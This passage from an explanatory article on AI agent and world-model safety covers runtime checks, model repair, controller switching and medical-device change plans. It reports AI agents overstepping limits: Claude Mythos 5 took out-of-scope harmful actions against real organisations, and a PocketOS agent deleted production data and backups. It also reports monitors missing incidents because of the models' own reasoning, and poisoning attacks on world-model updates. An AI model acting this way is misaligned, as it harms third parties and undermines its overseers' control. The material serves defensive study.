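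In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the run without the earlier work. The copies were much more likely to interpret these results as signs of a real system, which suggests that the model could interpret the evidence better than it did during the incident. An operator might use a fresh copy as a check during a task, although Anthropic used this method only to analyse the incident.

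Even with a correct probability, an agent must also consider how bad each possible mistake would be before it acts. Mythos 5 sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. It is safer to check whether the step would be acceptable in both cases, which is Fulton and Platzer's rule for choosing among candidate models. Attacking a real company is far worse than abandoning an exercise, so, as with the Cruise taxi, an agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation is not nearly confident enough to proceed. For such exercises, the operator has to provide the assurance and can do so by isolating the network, which Anthropic believes would have prevented these incidents.

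Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because this was correct, it is hard to tell how they would behave on a real network.

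The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test on the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. AISI had enabled internet access deliberately and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

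All these results come from Claude models in security exercises, a setting that encourages attacks. They are also a reason to be cautious about what a model reports. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

### Three checks that need no error bound

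Before acting, an agent can state the result it expects, and a program can compare that prediction with what happens. The prediction must be specific enough to fail if the agent's assumptions are wrong. At PocketOS, a prediction that the command would succeed would have come true. A useful prediction would have been that the command would remove one volume, used only by staging, and leave the number of production databases and backups unchanged.

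The comparison should not depend on the agent's own account of events. Anthropic found that monitors reviewing its models' written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors, designed to block actions during a run, reliably caught these behaviours.

An agent needs to check its assumptions before an irreversible action, because a comparison afterwards comes too late. Some tools offer a dry run, which lists the effects of a command without carrying it out. Otherwise, the agent can re-read the relevant state just before acting. It can usually look up a volume's connections without risk, whereas the delivery vehicle has to brake hard to test the road.

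Re-reading also limits the damage from stale records. Suppose other people change a set of files at random times, once every two hours on average. A list that the agent read 20 minutes ago has about a 15% chance of being out of date. If the agent read it one second ago, the chance is about 0.014%. A conditional command removes even that risk, because the storage system runs it only if the files' version number still matches the one the agent read. But these checks help only if they cover the relevant facts. At PocketOS, an up-to-date list of the staging files would not have shown that the volume also held production data.

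On repeated tasks, an operator can also count failed predictions and apply the betting tests described earlier. Suppose an agent enters invoices and predicts the new account balance after each one. At most 2% of its predictions should be wrong. One fair bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 5 after a wrong prediction and by 0.918 after a correct one. If the error rate rises to 10%, the wealth reaches 100 times its starting value after about 55 invoices. If a change to the accounting software makes every prediction wrong, the wealth passes that level after three invoices.

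### Matching detection to stakes, reversibility and reach

Checking every action in this way would take a lot of resources. In September 2025, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, proposed a way to decide where checks are most needed in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The paper starts from the premise that agents need new forms of failure detection because they can change their environment.

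The Partnership on AI proposes matching the intensity of failure detection to an action's stakes, its reversibility, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. An agent that can only read files needs less supervision than one with many tools, a long memory and permission to act alone. The Partnership cites safety-critical industries as evidence that failure detection can reduce harm. It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that badly calibrated monitors may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

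The PocketOS deletion ranks high on all three factors. It affected customers' live data and removed the backups, and the agent had used an access token with broad permissions, according to the AI Incident Database. The proposal would call for a check before such a command ran. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for a person to notice the problem and intervene.

The weakness is that judging the stakes and reversibility relies on the same assumptions that may be wrong. If the PocketOS agent had rated its own command, its guess about staging would have led to a low rating and no check. The operator should therefore decide in advance which types of command need approval, and have a separate program enforce this. For example, every deletion of a storage volume could require approval, whatever the agent expects it to affect.

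Srikumar, who leads the organisation's AI safety programme, argues in a co-written article in Tech Policy Press (2026) that relying on constraints alone means assuming developers can predict failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. That is a good reason to have both. But an accidental deletion is easy to predict, and a token limited to staging would have prevented this one without any monitoring.

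### How far the guarantees carry over

The invoice example works because the tasks are alike and a program can score every outcome. Both conditions often fail for general-purpose agents.

A change in an agent's mix of tasks can look like evidence that one of its assumptions is false. Suppose an agent's predictions are wrong for 2% of invoices and 20% of software repairs. If repairs make up 10% of its work, the overall error rate is 3.8%. If their share rises to 40%, the rate rises to 9.2%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of task. This change could also trigger an alarm from a conformal test on the errors, because the new tasks are not exchangeable with the old ones.

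Separate tests for each kind of task would solve this, but each test needs enough earlier cases, and a company may never have deliberately deleted a production volume. Irreversible actions tend to be rare, so statistical guarantees are weakest where a mistake would do the most harm. The guarantees for asking a mentor don't solve this problem either, because they rely on a measure of similarity, and a dangerous deletion can look just like hundreds of harmless ones.

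Other outcomes have no simple score. A program can compare two account balances, but judging whether a research summary is accurate may require a person or a second language model. Suppose a second model grades the work, misses 20% of failures and wrongly fails 3% of good results. If the true failure rate is 2%, the measured rate will be about 4.5%, and a betting test with a 2% limit would eventually raise a false alarm. The operator can set a higher limit, but the guarantee then applies to the grader's verdicts, not to the work. An update to the grader could also trigger an alarm or hide a real decline in the work.

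Checks on explicit conditions carry over better to language-model agents because they don't require repeated tasks or a score. Before a security exercise starts, a program can try to contact an outside server and cancel the run if it gets a reply. During the run, it can block any connection to a machine that isn't on the permitted list. Like ModelPlex's monitors, these checks compare the real environment with a stated assumption.

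They cover only the assumptions that someone has thought to write down. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

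## Correcting the model and restoring the system's authority

A backup that limits the delivery vehicle to 2 m/s keeps it safe on ice but makes it almost useless for deliveries, so the operator will want to end the interim period quickly. Before the planner can resume control, someone has to correct the model and then show that the correction works. *Towards Safe World Models* calls the second task assurance renewal, which means deciding whether the old safety claims still hold for the changed system. For example, a model that adapts well to ice may lose a property that an earlier test established.

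### Preserving the evidence

Engineers begin the repair by copying the records before the system overwrites them. A rolling log may hold only the last few hours, and a model that keeps learning will soon differ from the version that made the failed prediction. Engineers need that exact version to reproduce the residual. They also need the raw, timestamped sensor readings, the software and sensor settings, the planner's command, the command the vehicle carried out, and the reason for any intervention.

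The log must record the planner's command separately from the backup's. Suppose the planner commands 8 m/s but the backup holds the vehicle at 2 m/s. If the log pairs the planner's command with the result, a model trained on it will learn that a command of 8 m/s produces 2 m/s. That is correct for the vehicle and its backup together but false for the vehicle alone, and the planner would still be using it after the backup had handed back control. *Towards Safe World Models* cites simulations of the Recovery RL method as evidence that how such records are labelled affects learning.

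### New parameters or a new structure

Engineers then have to decide whether new parameter values are enough. Suppose 10% of the vehicle's stops are on ice, where it brakes at 2 m/s², and the rest are on dry road, where it brakes at 6 m/s². A single braking value fitted to all these stops would be the average, 5.6 m/s², which is wrong on both surfaces. A range that covered both values would force the planner to allow a stopping distance of 25 m everywhere. The model needs another variable, such as surface type, so that it can make a separate prediction for ice.

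One way to tell whether the model's structure is wrong, or only its parameter values, is to fit new values to part of the data and examine the residuals on the rest. If the residuals still vary with temperature or location, the structure is probably wrong. The same is true if a set-membership monitor has ruled out every parameter value.

Changing the model's structure takes more work than changing a parameter value. If a new parameter value stays within the range that the safety proof covers, the proof still holds. A new variable usually requires a new proof (though Fulton and Platzer's method edits the model and the proof together), and each surface needs its own calibration data. It is also easy to add the wrong variable, because four bad stops on one street are as consistent with an oil spill as with ice.

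Sometimes the controller needs to change rather than the world model. *Towards Safe World Models* describes AdaWM, a driving system that looks for a mismatch between the two and adapts only the one responsible.

### Why data from the interim period mislead

While the backup is in charge, it determines which data the system collects. At 2 m/s, the vehicle never brakes from 10 m/s and may never leave the quietest streets. A thousand hours of such driving would reveal almost nothing about stops from normal speed, even if the model predicted those hours well. Weighting the records, as Mittal and Gupta did, can't fill this gap because the backup's records contain no fast stops.

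Engineers have to collect the missing data through deliberate tests. On a closed icy track, they could brake from 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10 m/s. At a deceleration of 2 m/s², the stopping distances are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 m. The corrected model predicts each distance beforehand, and the engineers raise the speed only if the previous prediction was right.

An older idea was to train on the backup's interventions. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, paired a neural-network controller with a safety controller that looked several steps ahead and overrode unsafe commands. Frequent switching between the two can make a system behave badly, so they retrained the network to need fewer overrides. In the simplest version, the two controllers run together, the network trains on the resulting safe runs, and the cycle repeats until the safety controller stops intervening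 or a set number of rounds is reached. To preserve performance, a second version changes the network's behaviour as little as possible by constructing safe runs that the original network would have been most likely to produce.

The method worked in the case studies, including a simulated drive in which the safety controller had only an approximate model. But it repairs the neural network controller and treats the safety controller's model as correct. If the alarm has shown that this model is wrong, the network will learn its mistakes, and fewer overrides will show only that the two controllers agree.

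### Testing for lost abilities

Retraining on icy stops can make a neural network worse on other roads, which researchers call forgetting. Average error may hide this. Suppose average error falls from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s² after retraining, but the predicted deceleration on wet roads rises from a correct 4 m/s² to 4.6. At 10 m/s, the predicted stopping distance on a wet road shrinks from 12.5 to 10.9 m, so the vehicle is less safe in the rain.

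Mixing old data with new data reduces forgetting, and a fixed set of old test scenarios can reveal it. *Towards Safe World Models* also proposes checking whether an error is "decision critical", meaning that it changes a result such as which plans count as feasible, how the safest plans rank, or how large a safety margin the model predicts. Engineers can look for these changes by giving the old and corrected models the same list of plans. If the repair was meant to correct predictions for icy roads, changes there are expected, but a change on wet roads needs investigation, and only real stops can show which model is right.

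The survey examined studies of forgetting in world models, which mostly measured task scores. It points out that a good task score after an update doesn't show that the system still keeps a safe distance or can still recover from a mistake.

A controller trained inside the old model may also need retraining. If every road in training allowed braking of at least 5 m/s², the controller will still behave as it was trained to on those roads after engineers correct the model.

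### Verifying and recalibrating with fresh data

Each kind of change undermines different evidence. The main cases in *Towards Safe World Models* are these:

| What changed | What the developer has to recheck |
|---|---|
| The network that turns sensor readings into an internal state | Calibration based on that internal state |
| The predicted effects of actions | Uncertainty margins and any safety filter that uses the predictions |
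| The planner's cost function | The ranking of plans |
| Sensors or software | Time limits, such as those for detection and switching |

On the delivery vehicle, both the planner and the monitor that decides when the backup must take over need the new braking range.

The developer cannot use the stops that triggered the alarm to confirm that the correction works. The correction was chosen to fit them, so the new model will almost certainly predict them well. They are also an unrepresentative sample, because the monitor raised the alarm just when misses had piled up. Four misses in a row give an observed miss rate of 100%, even if the true rate is 30% or the alarm was false. The developer can still use these stops to reject a correction, since a new model that gets them wrong has not fixed the problem.

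A fresh test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a test passes a bad model 5% of the time. If a team tries 20 bad corrections and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The team should therefore develop the correction on one set of data and keep another for a single final test.

A new 99% split-conformal bound needs at least 99 calibration stops that were not used to train or choose the model. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2%, twice the target, is about 14% with 99 stops and about 0.5% with 999.

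Stops on the same frozen street on the same morning are too closely related to count as separate samples when setting an error bound for icy roads. If the developer instead takes the largest error from each morning, a 99% bound needs 99 icy mornings, which could take a single vehicle several winters. A fleet spread over several cities would collect them sooner. Until then, the developer could assume a braking deceleration of only 1 m/s² whenever the road might be frozen, which limits the vehicle to about 4.5 m/s with a 10 m gap.

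The calibration runs should also use the planner that will drive afterwards, because it will choose different manoeuvres with the corrected model. The planner can't drive normally until it has a bound, but it can collect the data on a closed track, or on the road while keeping gaps long enough for the backup to stop the vehicle even if the new model is wrong.

### When misleading data drive the update

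Repairing the model automatically after every alarm would shorten the interim period, but it would also let anyone who could cause an alarm and influence the data that followed change the model. A faulty sensor could have the same effect. If a wheel-speed fault makes the vehicle appear to brake at 8 m/s² when it actually brakes at 6 m/s², an automatic update could shorten the gap at 10 m/s to 6.25 m, although the vehicle needs 8.3 m to stop.

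Hu, Sun and Zheng measured the damage that corrupted update data can do in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026). They took world models trained on a million clean records and updated them with 5,000 new ones, letting a simulated attacker alter up to 10% of the new records. In their main comparison, the average score fell in all 12 control tasks, by 4% to 25%. They meant this as a worst case, and the attacker knew the model's design and parameters.

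Screening the new data hardly helped. Hu and colleagues used a CUSUM-style detector that accumulated the differences between the new records and the original model's predictions. On two tasks, it scored 0.509 and 0.520 at separating corrupted from clean data, where chance would give 0.5. On one of these tasks, it flagged 10% of the corrupted data and the same share of the clean data. Against a cruder attack, the score rose to 0.864, but the detector flagged only 40% of the corrupted data.

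Another defence, which discards the records that fit the original model worst, increased the damage on the task where Hu and colleagues tried it. They suspect it threw out clean records and kept corrupted ones. This filter is a poor choice after an alarm even without an attacker, because the records that fit the original model worst may be the only ones that describe the ice.

Adding clean data while keeping the number of corrupted records fixed weakened the attack but did not stop it. The experiments used standard defences that did not adapt to the attack, so they don't rule out better detectors. In all 12 tasks, the updated model made larger prediction errors in use than the original. A monitor might therefore detect the damage after release, but the vehicle would already be driving with the corrupted model.

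*Towards Safe World Models* recommends holding new data in an isolated store until they pass checks on their source, timing and agreement with other sensors. It warns against removing all unusual data, because rare events such as emergency stops show where danger begins. These checks can catch a forged file or a wrong clock, but they are less useful when a genuine sensor sends wrong readings on time, unless an independent sensor measures the same thing.

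Developers can limit the harm from corrupted data by letting updates that make the vehicle more cautious take effect at once, while requiring independent evidence and a person's approval for updates that permit higher speeds or shorter gaps. Corrupted data could still slow down a whole fleet, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous in traffic, but could not by themselves shorten its gaps.

If corrupted data get through, engineers need to know which components were trained on them, because restoring the old world model will not repair a controller that was trained in the corrupted one.

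### Returning control in stages

*Towards Safe World Models* recommends releasing the update gradually after the offline tests, through a shadow or canary deployment. In a shadow deployment, the corrected planner computes commands while the backup continues to drive. This can expose software crashes, slow calculations and strange decisions. But it tests the model's predictions only for the commands that the backup carries out, so the results have the same bias as the other interim data.

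A canary deployment gives the update real control of a few vehicles, but ruling out rare failures this way takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one hard stop in 1,000 takes longer than planned, the operator needs about 3,000 independent hard stops without such a failure. Ten vehicles making 20 hard stops a day each would need 15 days. During that time, the backup should still be able to rescue each vehicle if the corrected model is wrong, so the first stages need lower speeds or longer gaps.

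The operator should set the conditions for passing each stage before seeing the results. If residuals or interventions increase, possible responses include stopping further learning, restricting where the vehicle may drive, calling for human review and rolling back to an earlier version.

A rollback has to restore a working combination of components, including the model, planner, monitor thresholds and backup. Components from different versions may not work together, such as old thresholds with a new model or a new planner with an old backup. The survey proposes counting a rollback as successful only if the previous trusted combination is restored before the recovery deadline and passes a short test chosen in advance.

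Once a model has been falsified, that version can no longer be trusted, and restoring it with full authority would bring back the 10 m gap on ice. The last trusted configuration is the interim one, with the backup in control and speed limited to 2 m/s, so the operator has to keep it ready until the repaired system has been shown to be reliable.

*Towards Safe World Models* found little direct evidence for automatically re-certifying world models that keep changing. Most of the studies it examined of deployed systems tested one detector, one change of controller or one release. Few followed a system through several updates or checked whether faults returned after engineers repaired them.

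### Hysteresis and minimum dwell time

A vehicle near the limit of its model's validity could pass control back and forth between its planner and its backup many times a minute. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the planner than for taking it away. Suppose the vehicle estimates the available braking with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.2 m/s², and the backup takes over when the estimate falls below 5 m/s². If the planner returned as soon as the estimate rose above 5 m/s², control would switch about every second reading on a road that gives exactly 5 m/s². With a return threshold of 5.6 m/s², only about one reading in 740 on that road would be high enough to return control to the planner.

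A minimum dwell time is the shortest period for which a controller must stay in charge before the next switch. It is necessary because fast switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. In a toy example, a vehicle has a sideways error and an angle error. At each step:

- Controller A sets the angle error to zero and makes the sideways error twice the previous angle error.
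- Controller B sets the sideways error to zero and makes the angle error twice the previous sideways error.

From an angle error of 1, one step of controller A gives a sideways error of 2, and a second step of A removes it. If controller B takes the second step instead, it leaves an angle error of 4. Two consecutive steps of either controller bring the error to zero, but alternating between them doubles it at every step.

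On the delivery vehicle, the minimum time in control should apply to the backup. Applying it to the planner would keep the backup from taking over as soon as it is needed.

Engineers normally calculate the dwell time from the system's equations, which are exactly what is in doubt after a falsification. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, estimate it from data instead. They study a system that passes through several modes with unknown linear dynamics and learns the next mode only after each switch. Their algorithm keeps a confidence region for the dynamics of each mode, and uses it to choose both the control commands and how long to stay. At successive switches, the state x must satisfy

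E[‖xₖ₊₁‖²] ≤ α E[‖xₖ‖²] + βσ²,

where α is below 1, σ² is the variance of the noise and β is a constant. Large deviations therefore shrink on average from one switch to the next. With α = 0.5, the average squared deviation eventually settles at no more than about 2βσ².

Chekan and colleagues also bound the regret, the extra cost compared with a benchmark that knows the dynamics. For a fixed number of modes and ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected regret grows no faster than n^(3/4) + m, where n is the number of switches and m is the number of "malignant" switches, which tend to increase the cost of later ones. If malignant switches are rare, the bound on regret per switch halves when the number of switches increases 16-fold.

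The result fits the return of control in one respect, because the system knows which controller comes next and has to decide when to switch. However, it assumes known costs and linear dynamics that stay fixed within each mode. Its safety condition also limits an average, so a single run can still go badly. The dynamics of a car that starts to slide on ice are far from linear, and a developer would need to add a generous margin to any dwell time estimated this way.

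### False alarms over repeated repairs

Every repair starts a new monitor with its own chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 1% for each monitor, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten repairs could be almost 10%, and it can approach certainty as repairs continue. Vovk and colleagues' retraining rule has the same problem if a developer restarts the rule with the same limits after each retraining.

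The developer can keep the chance of any false alarm below a by limiting the false-alarm probability in cycle k to a/2ᵏ. Over K cycles, these limits add up to a(1 − 1/2ᴷ), which is less than a. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm is at most this sum, even if the cycles are dependent. Each monitor must still be valid on its own, with a bound from fresh calibration data.

The drawback is slower detection in later cycles. With a = 1%, a betting test raises its first alarm at 200 times the starting wealth, and the threshold doubles after every repair, reaching 102,400 times the starting wealth by the tenth cycle. With the earlier bet that multiplies wealth by 4 or 0.842, detecting a miss rate of 30% takes about 18 stops in the first cycle and 39 in the tenth. If every stop is a miss, as on ice, detection takes four stops in the first cycle and nine in the tenth.

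Shares of a/(k(k + 1)) also add up to less than a, but they shrink more slowly, so the tenth cycle needs about 31 stops instead of 39. They are the better choice for a developer who expects many repairs.

Mistaken approvals also accumulate. If a final test passes a bad repair 5% of the time and the results are independent, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten bad repairs. If genuine alarms keep occurring soon after repairs, the model probably has the wrong structure. The operator should then restrict the vehicle to conditions in which the model has proved accurate, rather than re-estimate the same parameters.

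### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has formalized part of this process by letting manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices apply for approval of future updates in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without another marketing submission.

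The guidance covers the three main routes to the US market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo classification for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and premarket approval for the riskiest. The section on methods, which the FDA calls the modification protocol, deals with data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

These parts closely match the steps for repairing a world model. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the guidance as covering separate test data, triggers for retraining, checks that an update has not harmed other functions, monitoring in real use and criteria for rollback. The main strength of such a plan is that the manufacturer commits to the tests before knowing how an update will perform.

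Its weakness is that it covers only foreseen changes. Healthcare Dive reports that updates must follow the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use. Re-estimating a parameter fits this arrangement well, but changing the model's structure after an unexpected failure may not. The manufacturer might then need a new submission while the device is restricted or out of service.

In November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had authorised plans in all three routes but no adaptive AI-enabled device. The approach has since spread internationally. On 6 August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document gives regulators principles for writing their own rules and lists the key elements of a manufacturer's plan, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles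 for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

Rules for generative AI are less settled. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, and requested comments on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, which differed widely on how to regulate these devices.
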